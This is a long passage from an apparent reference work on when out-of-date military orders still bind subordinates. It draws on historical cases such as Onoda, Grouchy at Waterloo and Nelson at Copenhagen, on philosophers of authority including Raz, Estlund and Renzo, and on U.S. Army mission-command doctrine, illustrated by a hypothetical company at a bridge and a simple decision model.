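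Some people doubt that Onoda was mistaken at all. *Mia's uncle bled to death* (Fulloon, 2022) quotes Beatrice Trefalt, a historian of the Japanese stragglers, who points out that he had access to newspapers and carried a transistor radio. Tsuda Shin, who ghostwrote Onoda's memoir, later wrote that Onoda's explanations of what he knew about the defeat were full of contradictions. *An Imaginary Hero* (Searching for Onoda), a web page raising funds to translate Tsuda's book, includes an extract. The page comes from the film-maker Mia Stewart, who has an interest in the question because her great-uncle was among the dead. Even so, she told HistoryNet that she could not prove when Onoda learned the truth.

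If he did know, his case is less about failing to recognise that the intent was outdated than about refusing to act on that knowledge. Another straggler, Shoichi Yokoi, knew by 1952 that the war was over, according to Mike Dash History, but hid on Guam until 1972 because he expected a court martial, and probably execution, if he went home.

The people of Lubang suffered most. Mike Dash History reports that 30 islanders were killed and 100 wounded over the three decades. NPR's *Japanese Soldier Who Fought On for 29 Years After WWII Dies* (2014) repeats a New York Times account that the islanders died in "skirmishes" with the group, which took them for guerrillas. The families' accounts in HistoryNet, some of which police reports support, instead describe the soldiers shooting or stabbing farmers who were working, eating or sleeping, sometimes in front of the farmers' children. Ayong Tagle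 was resting in a hut beside a rice field in 1964 when Onoda and Kozuka arrived; his fellow workers fled and later found him beheaded. VERA Files' *Following Onoda's Trail* (2014) reports that farmers lost cattle and left fruit unpicked out of fear. President Ferdinand Marcos pardoned Onoda without an investigation.

A sincere belief that the war was still on would explain why Onoda stayed in the jungle, but it would not excuse killing farmers, which was a crime even in wartime.

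### Cancelling an order so that people believe it

In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller named Norio Suzuki found Onoda and told him the war was over. Onoda refused to leave without orders from his commanding officer, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi. The Japanese government traced Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller, and he flew to Lubang. On 9 March he read out an order stating that the army had ceased all combat activity and that Onoda's unit was relieved of its duties. Its members were to place themselves under the nearest superior officer or, if they could not find one, contact the American or Philippine forces. Onoda surrendered the next day.

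Yamashita had more authority than Taniguchi, but Onoda had no way to tell whether the leaflets came from Yamashita, whereas he could recognise Taniguchi in person. Taniguchi's order also named the unit it applied to and told its members what to do next, so Onoda could give himself up by obeying it. For someone in Yokoi's position, the protection of acting under orders might matter more than the news that the war was over.

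The arrangement was still fragile because it depended on one man. If Taniguchi had died in the war, nobody could have met Onoda's condition. A commander who sends a unit out of contact should settle beforehand who can recall it, name a deputy, and agree on a form of proof that does not depend on either person's survival.

Sometimes the authority behind an order disappears. In June 1865 James Waddell, captain of the Confederate raider *Shenandoah*, was capturing American whaling ships in the North Pacific. He read in a newspaper that Robert E. Lee had surrendered but that the Confederate president had vowed to fight on, and he continued his attacks. In August he met a British ship whose crew told him that the Confederacy had fallen. He stowed his guns and sailed for England to surrender. No Confederate government remained to cancel his orders, and it was much more sensible to accept the word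 of neutrals who had no reason to lie to him than to insist on hearing the news from his commander in person.

Armies authenticate ordinary radio orders with a challenge and reply. The receiver picks an entry from a secret table that both sides hold, and the caller has to give the matching answer. The tables change often, so a captured one soon loses its value. A correct answer shows that the caller has the table, but an enemy may be forcing the caller to send the order. British agents in the occupied Netherlands therefore included a security check in their messages to show that they were free. In 1942 the Germans captured a radio operator, Huub Lauwers, and made him transmit. He left out his check, as he had been trained to do. His headquarters in London ignored the omission and kept sending agents. The Germans captured about fifty of them over the whole operation.

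The more harm an order could do if it were false, the more proof a subordinate should demand before obeying it. An order to pause for ten minutes would waste only ten minutes if it were false, so she can reasonably obey it while she checks. She should demand much better proof before she blows up or abandons a bridge.

### The crossing to the south

At 03:40, B Company's sentries hear heavy engines moving south along the west bank. Twenty minutes later they see shaded lights on the water about four kilometres away. No engineers have come to check the bridge, and the battalion is not answering its radio. The brigade appears to be crossing somewhere else.

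The company commander can infer that many vehicles are near the river to the south and that someone is working on the water. The vehicles came from the brigade's side of the river, so they are probably friendly. The whole brigade is now less likely to cross at her bridge at 06:00.

She cannot infer that the brigade has given up the bridge. The lights could belong to a second crossing, meant to get the force over faster. They could also be a feint to draw enemy soldiers away from the village, in which case her task matters more. The brigade commander wanted a crossing kept open for fuel and ambulances, and a permanent bridge would serve that purpose better than a floating one, even if the main crossing has moved.

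She also has no sign that the purpose has lapsed. A brigade that crosses four kilometres to the south is presumably still trying to reach the junction. To doubt that, she would need different evidence, such as a report that the enemy column had already passed the junction. Her order may be out of date, but so far she has only weak evidence of that.

The radio silence is almost no evidence of whether the order still stands, since the battalion headquarters could be moving, jammed or busy with the new crossing. The battalion commander probably already knows about the vehicles to the south. He may not know that B Company has heard nothing about them, or what its sentries can see of the bridge and the houses beyond it.

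If an unfamiliar voice on the radio now told her to leave the bridge and could not answer her challenge, she would learn only that someone wanted the company to leave. The speaker might be a tired operator using yesterday's authentication table, or the enemy. She could check by sending a runner to the battalion or calling the neighbouring company on another frequency, and could ask both about the lights on the river.

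## Why an outdated order may still bind, and when it stops

By 04:00 B Company's commander has some evidence that the brigade is crossing elsewhere. Even if she were certain that her task no longer served its purpose, she would not automatically be free to drop it. Other units may still be relying on her, and she may be wrong about what her commander would want instead.

### Whose intent, and as of when

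"Follow the commander's intent" can mean following what the commander meant when issuing the order, what that commander would want if they knew the current facts, or what a reasonable commander would want. These usually require the same action while the plan is working, but they can require different actions once the facts change.

On 17 June 1815 Napoleon sent Marshal Grouchy to pursue the Prussian army, which he had beaten the day before, and to find out whether it meant to join Wellington's. The next day Grouchy heard heavy gunfire from Waterloo. Étienne Gérard, one of his corps commanders, urged him to march towards it, but Grouchy replied that his orders were to follow the Prussians and kept going. At about one o'clock Napoleon, who had learned that Prussian troops were approaching his flank, ordered Grouchy to join him, but the order arrived too late to help.

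Grouchy's decision fits what Napoleon had told him on the 17th, but once Napoleon knew where the Prussians were, he wanted what Gérard had advised. Historians still argue about whether Grouchy could have reached the battle in time.

The original meaning has the advantage that the commander actually decided it. It is also fixed, and every unit received the same version, so neighbouring units can predict what someone following it will do. But a commander writes with certain facts in mind and may have intended nothing about other circumstances. If the brigade commander never considered what B Company should do if the brigade crossed to the south, studying his 22:00 order will not reveal the answer.

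Asking what the commander would now want avoids this problem. It combines his priorities with facts that only the subordinate knows. But nobody can observe what he would want, so she has to imagine his answer and may attribute her own opinions to him. In Shattuck's experiment, company commanders matched their battalion commander's wishes only about half the time, even with a usable intent statement. She also has to decide which facts to tell the imaginary commander. He might release her company if he hears only about the lights on the river, but probably not if he also hears that ambulances are driving towards her bridge.

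The test of what a reasonable commander would want is easier for an outsider to apply, including an officer who has never met her superior or an inquiry that meets a year later. But reasonable commanders disagree, particularly about risk, and the army gave this decision to one of them. In February 1943 Hitler ordered a German corps to hold the city of Kharkov. Its commander, the SS general Paul Hausser, asked to withdraw before Soviet forces surrounded him. His superiors refused, and he withdrew anyway. Hitler knew the corps was in danger and still wanted the city held, so his order was not out of date in the sense that better information would have changed his mind. Most competent commanders would probably have given up the city, and many people will sympathise with the withdrawal. But a subordinate who may always appeal to a reasonable commander can overrule any superior whose informed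 decision she dislikes.

A subordinate therefore does best to follow what her own commander would want now if he knew that other units may still be following the original plan. What he wrote is her main evidence of what he would want. When she knows very little about him, she can consider what a reasonable commander would want. She can also use that standard to check her guess. If most commanders would find the guess bizarre, she needs unusually good evidence that he would want it.

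### Raz's account of authority

Even if a subordinate correctly guesses what her commander would want, she may not be entitled to act on it, because his order still stands. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's.

People usually decide what to do by weighing the reasons on each side, but Raz thought that an order is both a reason to act and a reason not to act on some of the other reasons. He called the second kind an exclusionary reason. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he described a soldier whose officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend argues that he should refuse. The soldier admits that the friend may be right, but says that it isn't for him to decide.

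Raz explains when this attitude makes sense by starting with the reasons a person has before anyone gives her an order. B Company's commander already has reasons to help trap the enemy, keep her soldiers alive and spare the villagers. An order should be based on reasons like these. These reasons must also bear on the circumstances the order covers, according to Raz's wording as reported in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right* (Himma, 2007).

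*The Service Conception* (2017) sets out Raz's test, the "normal justification thesis", which is met when the subordinate would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she intended to be guided by the commander's orders than if she did not. Raz added that the matter must be one where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing where a brigade crosses a river easily meets this condition, but choosing a spouse probably would not.

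If both conditions hold, the order replaces the reasons that the commander was supposed to weigh. The subordinate should not weigh the order alongside those reasons, because that would count them twice. For example, if the battalion commander considered the danger to B Company when he chose the bridge, the company commander cannot cite that danger as a reason to stay on the west bank.

A commander's authority depends on whether a subordinate generally decides better by following orders than by relying on her own judgment, so one bad order does not end it. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, quotes Raz's remark that authorities would have no point unless their decisions were "binding even if mistaken". If the subordinate had to confirm that an order was correct before it could bind her, she would have to do all the thinking that the order was supposed to save her.

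### What is left of an outdated order

Renzo distinguishes two reasons why an authority may be better placed to decide. It may have better information and expertise, or people may need someone to choose one course for all of them when several would do. An outdated order can still coordinate people's actions even if it no longer reflects better information and expertise.

B Company's order reflects what the battalion commander knew at 22:00. By 04:00 he may know much more, but none of it is in the order. His present knowledge gives the company commander a good reason to reach him, but hardly any reason to trust his old instructions. If the radio were working, she would have more reason to trust them, because his silence would suggest that he had looked at the new situation and left her task unchanged. But the radio is dead, so she can't infer this from his silence.

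Despite all this, units may still need to coordinate. Engineers may be on their way to check the bridge for explosives. The artillery may have orders to fire on ground that the plan leaves empty of friendly troops, and B Company would be in danger if it moved there on its own initiative. The engineers and the artillery need B Company to be where they expect it, whether or not the order is the best one available.

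Renzo discusses an extreme version of this point from the philosopher Victor Tadros, who imagines a machine that picks meeting points at random. People who have agreed to go wherever it sends them can coordinate well, although the machine has no information and no authority. Renzo replies that the agreement produced the coordination, and that authorities are for situations in which people have not agreed. Soldiers are closer to Tadros's case than most people, because they have trained to treat the latest order as the common plan. An outdated order can therefore coordinate them even if its content is no longer better than a guess.

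But an order coordinates people only while they follow it. If every other unit has received new instructions and moved south, a company that stays at the bridge is no longer coordinated with them. Its commander should therefore ask who is still relying on her, as well as whether the order was sensible.

An order can also lapse in part. "Secure the bridge by 06:00" sets a place and a time. If the brigade now needs the bridge only for fuel trucks that will arrive at noon, the place still matters but the deadline doesn't. An instruction to stay out of a neighbouring unit's area might still apply after both the place and the deadline have lapsed, because its purpose is to stop friendly units from shooting at each other.

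Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (2021) criticises Raz's account for requiring people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. This is especially difficult for a subordinate out of contact, because whether she would do better by following the order depends on what her commander knew and what other units are doing now, neither of which she can find out. Raz explains what would make an outdated order stop binding, but a company commander who is out of contact may be unable to tell whether it has happened.

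### Huntington on obedience and professional judgement

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, has a reputation for demanding unconditional obedience from soldiers. Moseman's review of House's book on military intelligence reports that House reads Huntington this way and objects that blind obedience is untenable for an ethical military leader. Parts of *The Soldier and the State* (1957) support this reading. Huntington wrote that a military man who receives a legal order from an authorised superior obeys it at once and does not substitute his own views.

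Huntington then made an exception that closely fits outdated orders. It applies when a subordinate expects an order to end in disaster and has either protested without success or had no chance to protest. Because obedience exists to further the superior's objective, Huntington thought disobedience might be justified, but only if the subordinate knows the objective thoroughly, circumstances have arisen that the superior neither foresaw nor knows about, and disobeying is the only way to achieve the objective. He expected this to be rare, because disobedience disrupts the whole organisation and the damage will normally outweigh whatever the subordinate gains. He also thought subordinates should assume that their superiors know more than they do.

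That last assumption is weakest when communications have failed. The superior may know more overall, but neither she nor the subordinate can learn what the other knows. Disruption does no less damage, however, and may do more, because the subordinate cannot warn anyone that she is about to depart from the order. Huntington and Raz therefore reach much the same conclusion through different arguments. The remaining difference is that Huntington thinks a subordinate may occasionally be justified in departing from the letter of an order to save its purpose, while the U.S. Army's doctrine of disciplined initiative makes doing so a duty.

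Huntington was less willing to presume superior knowledge in politicians than in senior officers. He thought an officer could refuse a statesman's order if it was absurd on purely military grounds, and he cited the movement of battalions, in which Hitler interfered, as something statesmen have no business deciding. On this view, Hausser's withdrawal is easier to defend than it would be if the decision he defied had been an experienced general's, although officers can misuse the distinction by calling every unwelcome political decision a military one.

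He also argued that a junior officer with better ideas than outdated military doctrine may sometimes be justified in disobeying to advance them, if the gain in efficiency outweighs the damage to the chain of command. Professional competence is the final standard in these cases too.

### Estlund and McMahan on mistaken orders

An outdated order may also require a subordinate to hurt people for a purpose she believes no longer exists. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund defends following some unjust orders. He imagines a jailer named Jason who watches a trial and sees the jury ignore evidence that clears the defendant. The jury acts honestly under fair rules but convicts an innocent man. Jason could let the man escape, but Estlund thinks he should jail him, because the court honestly tried to find the truth and Jason may not replace its verdict with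 his own. Estlund extends the argument to an executioner and then to a soldier whose country has gone to war unjustly after a fair and competent public debate.

For Estlund, an order binds only if the procedure that produced it has a real tendency to get things right, which excludes orders from a government that does not care whether its wars are just. Jason may also have a duty to contest the verdict before he carries it out. And the authority is entitled to obedience only within a "range of error". An order falls outside that range, and does not bind, if it would be "not even close" to just even if the authority had its facts right, or if it is based on a wholly unreasonable view of the facts.

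The philosopher Jeff McMahan, author of *Killing in War* (2009), holds that soldiers remain responsible for whom they kill, even when an institution demands the killing. Estlund quotes him as saying that some acts "cannot become permissible even if they are demanded by institutions" that are just and important, and that executing someone known to be innocent is certainly one of them. *Friday Philosophy*, the Mises Institute's review of the book, adds that for McMahan the duty to disobey an unjust command can hold even when disobedience brings harsh penalties.

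Estlund replies that McMahan must either say that the jailer should also ignore the verdict or explain why death makes a difference that twenty years in prison does not. This is a fair challenge, but the analogy has a weakness. Renzo notes that the convicted man lives under the same court as the jailer, and so may have a duty to accept its mistakes. But the people an army attacks, like the villagers beside the bridge, never came under its government's authority, so they owe nothing to its chain of command.

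Both philosophers write about orders that were wrong from the start, whereas an outdated order may have been right when the commander gave it. This makes Estlund's defence much weaker for outdated orders. Jason can say that the court heard the evidence and reached a decision, but B Company's commander cannot say the same about anything that happened after 22:00. *The Weight of Authority in War* (Estlund, 2025) lists the conditions most favourable to obedience, including that the authority has considered whatever relevant evidence the soldier has. An outdated order nearly always fails this condition. A closer parallel would be a jailer who finds new evidence after the trial and cannot reach the court.

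Estlund also allows that there might be an exception for a jailer who saw the crime and knows the convict did not commit it. He doubts a soldier could be equally certain about the justice of a war. But she can be that certain a bridge has collapsed, so the exception would apply more often to outdated orders than to his examples.

Estlund does not say whether to judge an order by the facts when it was issued or when it is carried out. An order to attack a defended house may be well within the range of error given the facts at 22:00, but far outside it by 05:00, after the defenders have left and a family has moved back in. If the subordinate knows about the change, only the later test makes sense. The earlier test would oblige her to do something she knows is pointless and cruel because of an honest mistake by someone who could not have known.

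Estlund and McMahan therefore disagree less about outdated orders than about unjust wars. If following the order would kill people for a purpose that has lapsed, McMahan's objection applies fully and Estlund has little to say in reply. If it would only keep a company on an empty riverbank for another two hours, McMahan's argument barely applies, and the need for coordination is usually reason enough to stay. Luciano Venezia and Rodrigo Sánchez Brígido argue in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism* (2023) that neither Estlund nor Renzo adequately distinguishes the seriously wrong orders that bind from those that don't. This criticism has some merit, since Estlund himself says that "not even close" is vague.

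### Obedience as negotiation

In *On Obedience* (2020), Pauline Shanks Kaurin, then teaching military ethics at the U.S. Naval War College, questions whether obeying and disobeying are a subordinate's only two options. A review in *Ethics & International Affairs* says she treats them as a "range of intention and action". In her account, someone who doubts an order negotiates with the person who gave it, and they argue in terms both accept, such as duty, honour and the constitution. She links this to mission command. Her position lies between those who would leave the matter to individual conscience and those who expect obedience in all but the clearest cases.

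This is a good description of what healthy units do, and it shows how much room there is between following an order to the letter and refusing it. B Company's commander could keep preparing to take the bridge while she asks for confirmation. The Australian Army Research Centre picks out questions from the book, including whether a "slow roll", in which subordinates drag their feet over an order, is disobedience, delayed obedience or something else. For an outdated order, the answer depends on whether the commander who gave it knows about the delay. He can correct a subordinate who delays openly, but if she hides the delay, he will keep planning around a unit that isn't coming.

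However, negotiation needs a second person, and orders often become outdated because nobody can get through to update them. Most of the negotiating then has to happen in advance, in the "what if" part of a back-brief. Shanks Kaurin's emphasis on judgement within professional norms also helps, because those norms still apply to an officer on her own.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing On Obedience* (2020) criticises the book for saying little about power. Its reviewer argues that Shanks Kaurin seems to assume superiors have more power to coerce, when in practice their subordinates often do. For example, a company commander might be out of radio contact and have a hundred armed soldiers around her. Her battalion commander cannot make her do anything until morning, so he relies almost entirely on her own sense of when his order binds.

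### Whether this is still authority

A sceptic could object to all of these accounts that if the subordinate may decide when an order has lapsed, she seems to obey only when she agrees. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority*, describes a command as one of several acts that transfer a decision from one person to another. If the subordinate can take the decision back whenever she thinks circumstances have changed, it is hard to see how the command transferred it. Her commander then cannot plan on her being at the bridge, because she will go only if she still agrees with the order.

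Raz anticipated part of this worry in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he distinguished a clear mistake from a great one. The total of a long sum could be wrong by thousands, and no one could tell without adding it up again. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total must be wrong, even if only by a little. Similarly, a subordinate who drops an order because it is clearly outdated has not redone her commander's reasoning. She can see that the bridge has collapsed without having any view on whether the brigade should be chasing the enemy.

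This works when a bridge has collapsed, but not every order is so obviously outdated. Deciding whether a second crossing is still worth having requires knowing at least some of the brigade commander's reasoning.

Renzo's answer covers more of these harder cases. He treats an order as creating a presumption, so the person who receives it obeys by default, without weighing the reasons for and against, unless she is justified in believing that the authority has made a mistake and is sufficiently confident of it. A quick check for mistakes is usually enough, but she should look harder when a mistake is likely or would do serious harm. Renzo applies this to a driver at a red light on a deserted road at night, with perfect visibility. Raz thought the driver ought to stop. Renzo thinks the driver can easily be confident enough to go, but that traffic law would fail if drivers stopped only after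 finding a good reason to.

Estlund objected that a threshold based on confidence leaves out how terrible the result of obeying might be, and asked whether a soldier should obey an order that might bring down civilisation just because she was not quite sure. Renzo replied that disobeying can be equally disastrous. If doubtful orders did not bind, commanders could not count on obedience when a strange-looking order was the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Both points are right, and together they suggest that the confidence a soldier needs before disobeying should depend on how much harm could come from obeying and from disobeying. She should need less confidence to refuse to shell a house than to leave a position that protects another unit.

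Mission command also provides a reply to the sceptic. When commanders issue an intent and tell subordinates to act on it if the plan fails, they authorise departures from the plan. A subordinate who departs on those terms is using a power that her commander gave her and could have withheld. This reply works only as far as the commander did delegate, so it does not apply to an officer whose orders forbid her to move without permission.

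Even if these replies are right, a commander who lets officers judge whether an order has lapsed gives up some predictability, because two careful officers with the same evidence will sometimes disagree. An exhausted officer facing a dangerous assault also has a strong motive to conclude that the assault is no longer needed. She should ask whether she would find the same evidence convincing if it meant sending her company somewhere more dangerous.

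### B Company's order at 04:00

The order to secure the bridge still binds B Company, because engineers, fuel trucks and ambulances may all be heading there. Given what the company commander knows, the best guess is that the brigade commander would rather have a second crossing than not.

The 06:00 deadline binds her less firmly. It made sense because the whole brigade was going to arrive then. If she could meet it only with a hurried assault through occupied houses, she could no longer assume that her superiors had weighed that harm in light of the current facts.

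Suppose a runner came back from the battalion's last position with reliable news that the fuel and ambulances had also gone south, and that no other unit was expecting B Company at the bridge. The old order would then no longer reflect better information than she had, and nobody would be relying on it, so it would stop binding her even though nobody had cancelled it. She would still be bound by the brigade commander's intent, because the enemy would still be on the road north.

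## Deciding whether to comply, ask or depart from the order

B Company's commander can follow her order, ask about it, or depart from it, which means acting against its wording to serve its purpose. At 04:00 the order still binds her, but new evidence could arrive at any minute, and she may have to choose before anyone answers her.

### The U.S. Army's test

The U.S. Army sets out its test in paragraphs 1-59 to 1-64 of ADP 6-0. The test, like disciplined initiative, begins when a subordinate realises that her orders no longer suit the situation. The enemy may have done something nobody foresaw, or a more serious threat may have appeared. She may also see an opportunity that offers a better chance of success than the original plan, even though the order is still sound and carrying it out would do some good.

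She then has to consider at least whether the benefit of acting outweighs the risk of desynchronisation (the harm to a wider operation when one unit acts out of step with the others) and whether the action will further the higher commander's intent. The two answers can conflict. For example, a company that chases a fleeing platoon may further an intent to destroy the enemy but run into an area that friendly artillery is about to shell.

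If a subordinate has time, she tries to tell her commander what has changed and what she recommends before departing from her orders. He can then refuse, or work out how her plan affects other units and arrange support for it. If she cannot reach him, or if the opportunity will soon pass, she must depart from her orders. If she is unsure whether to call him or seize a fleeting opportunity, she should act, provided she can do so within his intent. Afterwards she reports as soon as she can.

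Someone who read only the last few steps could badly misapply them. The rule that a subordinate must depart from the order when she cannot reach her commander makes sense only if she has already concluded that the order no longer fits and that departing is worth the disruption. Otherwise, every unit with a broken radio would have to abandon its task. Similarly, the instruction to act when in doubt covers doubt about whether to call first, not doubt about whether the order is out of date, which is B Company's problem at 04:00. The test also gives little help when the intent itself has lapsed.

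The preference for action is old. The Army's 1941 field regulations warned that commanders would punish inaction and missed opportunities more severely than errors of judgement. The usual reason for this preference is that a missed opportunity may not come back, as Ewell found at Gettysburg. That reasoning supports seizing ground more than leaving it. Andrew acted decisively on what he believed when he withdrew from the hill at Maleme, and his army never recovered it.

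The U.S. Army also describes a course between asking and departing from the order. Subordinates should, as far as possible, report what they intend to do and then do it unless their commander forbids it. The U.S. Navy calls a similar practice command by negation. The commander doesn't have to spend time composing an answer, but he can still stop a mistake. This works only if he has received the message, so the subordinate should ask for an acknowledgement. If her radio is dead and she takes the silence for consent, she has departed from her order.

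The German army's 1933 field manual, *Truppenführung*, required an officer who changed his mission or did not carry it out to report this at once, take responsibility for the consequences, and keep the whole situation in mind. The American rule is mostly similar but treats responsibility differently. Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use the authority he delegates, while he remains responsible for what they do with it. The German rule put more of the burden on the officer who departed from the order, which probably discouraged some careless departures and perhaps some good ones too.

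### General Milley and Hill 102

*Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports a speech that General Mark Milley, then the U.S. Army's chief of staff, gave in Washington in May 2017. Milley expected units in future wars to lose contact with headquarters for long periods. He wanted subordinates to know that they could disobey a specific order so as to accomplish its purpose, but the disobedience had to be "disciplined", not "willy-nilly".

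Milley gave the example of a young officer ordered to seize Hill 101, whose commander has told him the purpose is to destroy the enemy. The officer finds the enemy on Hill 102. Milley thought he should take Hill 102 and shouldn't have to call back for permission.

The phrase startled people, although War on the Rocks noted that one of Milley's predecessors had endorsed "selective disobedience" in the late 1970s. A separate War on the Rocks article gave two premises behind the example: accomplishing the mission matters more than obeying, and the person closer to the action, if fully informed, may be better placed to judge what will accomplish it.

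Milley's conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. His officer knows where the enemy is, but he may not know why his commander chose Hill 101. Another company might need it as cover for its own advance, or aircraft might be on their way to bomb Hill 102. "Destroy the enemy" is also such a broad purpose that almost any attack would serve it. The example shows how to answer the Army's question about intent but leaves out the one about desynchronisation. If the officer has a working radio and the enemy is not about to leave, he loses very little by making a short call, and it could save his company from being bombed. Under the doctrine that the Army published two years later, subordinates should try to make the call when they have time, which is more cautious than Milley's position.

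In the foreword to *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (Finney and Klug, 2016), Lieutenant General Robert Brown quotes a retired colleague, James Dubik, who wanted units able to act "not only in the absence of orders but also contrary to orders". Brown also describes Dubik's diagram of how far this freedom extends. The commander's intent is a box, with his preferred solution in the middle. A subordinate's solution will usually land somewhere else inside the box, and the commander accepts the distance between the two as risk. If it lands outside, he has to coach the subordinate back in. In this model, a departure that the commander would not have chosen can still be a good one.

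### A model of the choice

The model below is original to this reference, and no army uses it. It assigns numbers to the considerations in the American test to show how they conflict.

Suppose that at 04:30 a lost supply driver reaches B Company's sentries. He tells them that the whole brigade is crossing in the south and that nobody is guarding the northern side of the new crossing. The company could march there in about an hour. Its commander now thinks the brigade would probably want her there. Her battalion still isn't answering, but the neighbouring company has offered to relay a message.

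Let complying with the order be worth 0, so that the other options count as better or worse than staying at the bridge. If she departs and is right, the brigade gains G. If she departs and is wrong, it loses L, because engineers or ambulances may arrive at a bridge that nobody is holding. With p as the chance that she is right, departing is worth

pG − (1 − p)L.

If she asks first, she goes south only when the answer confirms that she should. Let r be the chance of a correct and timely answer, and δ (delta) the share of the gain that survives the delay. Asking is then worth

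rpδG.

This formula has no loss term, because a correct answer stops her from leaving when she should stay. In the model, she keeps to her order if no answer comes.

If G = 10, L = 6, p = 0.7 and r = 0.9, departing from the order is worth 7 − 1.8 = 5.2. If the relay takes a few minutes and 90% of the gain remains (δ = 0.9), asking is worth 5.67, so she should ask. If it takes so long that only half the gain remains, asking is worth 3.15, so she should depart. With these values, the two options are worth the same when about 83% of the gain remains.

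Departing is better than complying when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which means when p exceeds L/(G + L). Here that threshold is 6/16, or 0.375. She could therefore have reason to go even if she is probably wrong, as long as nobody can answer her and the possible gain is large enough. If the possible loss from leaving the bridge were 20 instead of 6, she would need to be at least 67% sure.

| Chance that she is right (p) | Depart | Ask, short delay (δ = 0.9) | Ask, long delay (δ = 0.5) |
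|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.2 | 2.43 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.05 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 5.2 | 5.67 | 3.15 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 7.29 | 4.05 |

The row for 0.5 matters because the company commanders in Shattuck's study matched their battalion commander's wishes only about half the time. An officer who feels 70% sure may be right only half the time. At p = 0.5, asking is slightly better than departing even if half the gain disappears while she waits. Overconfidence can therefore lead her to depart when she should ask, and she cannot easily detect it in herself. A subordinate who has often practised "what if" questions with her commander has at least some record to check her confidence against.

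All the model's numbers are guesses, so the gap between 5.67 and 5.2 means nothing by itself. Delay is the only drawback of asking in the model, but a radio call can also show the enemy where a unit is, and a runner can be captured. The model also leaves out the chance that the answer is wrong. The battalion might tell her to move because it does not know that ambulances are heading for her bridge.

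It also leaves out some of her choices. If no answer comes, she could still go south late. Suppose the missing 10% are all cases where no answer comes, and δ is 0.9. A late departure is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 1.8 = 4.5, and asking, then going anyway if no answer comes, is worth 5.67 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 6.12. She could also leave one platoon to watch the bridge and take the others south, which might keep much of the gain and avoid most of the loss.

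The model also leaves out other commanders' decisions. If the driver told the neighbouring company the same story, its commander might do the same calculation and march south too. Each choice would be sensible on its own, but together they would leave the riverbank empty. The model leaves out the law as well. A large enough G would appear to justify anything, so she should use the model only to compare lawful options.

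With a relay available, B Company's commander should ask. Her message should report that the bridge is standing and no engineers have come, and repeat what the driver told her. It should then recommend leaving a platoon and moving the rest of the company south at a stated time, so that the battalion commander can answer in one word. While she waits, she keeps preparing to take the bridge, so that she loses little if he tells her to stay.

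### Nelson at Copenhagen

On 2 April 1801 a British fleet attacked the Danish ships moored in front of Copenhagen. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *The Battle of Copenhagen, 2 April 1801*, the aim was to force Denmark out of the Armed Neutrality, a hostile league of northern powers. Admiral Sir Hyde Parker commanded the fleet and stayed to the north, while his second-in-command, Horatio Nelson, led the attack.

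According to History Today's *Nelson's Victory at Copenhagen*, gun smoke hid most of the battle from Parker, but he could make out distress signals on British ships that had run aground, and the Danes were plainly still fighting. At about 1.15 p.m. he signalled the fleet to discontinue the action. Colonel William Stewart, who was with Nelson, recalled that Nelson repeated the order angrily and added, "Now damn me if I do!" In the more famous version, Nelson put a telescope to his blind eye and said he really did not see the signal. He kept his own signal for closer action flying and won the battle.

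Historians disagree about whether Parker's recall was an order. Robert Southey, an early biographer of Nelson, wrote that Parker meant it as a kindness, expecting Nelson to ignore it if he could carry on and wanting to protect him from blame if he had to retreat. The Naval Historical Society of Australia also calls the signal "permissive", and Jonathan Gifford's blog post *April 2nd 1801 I see no ships* repeats that Parker hoped Nelson would ignore it if he could. If they are right, Nelson used discretion that Parker had given him and did not disobey an order.

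The Spectator's *Making attack decisions* rejects this, because ships nearer to Parker obeyed. One of their captains, Edward Riou, was killed by Danish fire as his frigate turned away. His obedience is good evidence of how those who received the signal understood it. Parker may have privately hoped that Nelson would use his judgement, but the signal was an order for every ship to stop, with no option to continue. Nelson's joke about his blind eye suggests that he understood this too, since an officer who thought he had permission to continue would have had no reason to pretend that he had missed the signal.

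Times Higher Education's *Why Nelson should have deployed his good eye* reports a third explanation. The log of Parker's flagship, which a researcher named Sparrow found in the Public Record Office, records that a boat arrived with urgent news. Parker at once sent his chief of staff to call off the attack. Cavendish, in *The Battle of Copenhagen*, notes that Britain and Denmark were not formally at war, so political news could have changed Britain's aims during the battle.

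Under the modern American test, Nelson has a strong case on intent, because the fleet had come to break the Danish defences and he was close to doing it. He also had reason to think Parker knew less about the fighting than he did. Obeying was dangerous too, because, as Gifford points out, a retreat would have taken Nelson's ships across the fire of Danish guns that were still in action. The model above sets complying at 0, but for Nelson it could have been the worst choice.

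Nelson's refusal is harder to defend on grounds of coordination. For part of the afternoon he and Parker flew contradictory signals, and captains had to decide which to follow. Parker caused most of this confusion by signalling a general recall during a battle he could not see, but Nelson prolonged it by refusing to obey.

Parker's recall also deserves more weight than an order from the night before, like B Company's, because he signalled in the middle of the battle and might have known something new. Nelson could judge from his own deck whether he was winning, but not whether his government still wanted him to win, which is what he needed to ask if the story of the boat is true.

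### Sinai, 1956

In October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai Peninsula. Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, described how he gave a unit commander his orders. He would point out the Suez Canal on a map, tell the commander not to signal for more men or vehicles because there were none, and expect him there in 48 hours.

Under the plan, two divisional task forces were to move into position and then wait for orders from the government, Hammel explains, because the next step depended on what Britain, France and Egypt did. Dayan wanted the opening moves to look like a raid, so that Israel could pull back if its partners failed to act. But Assaf Simhoni, who headed Israel's Southern Command, did not want to lose time and sent an armoured brigade into Sinai early. Dayan was furious, but by the time he found out, the brigade was already deep in Egyptian territory, and he decided to use it there.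 It got behind the main Egyptian position in the centre.

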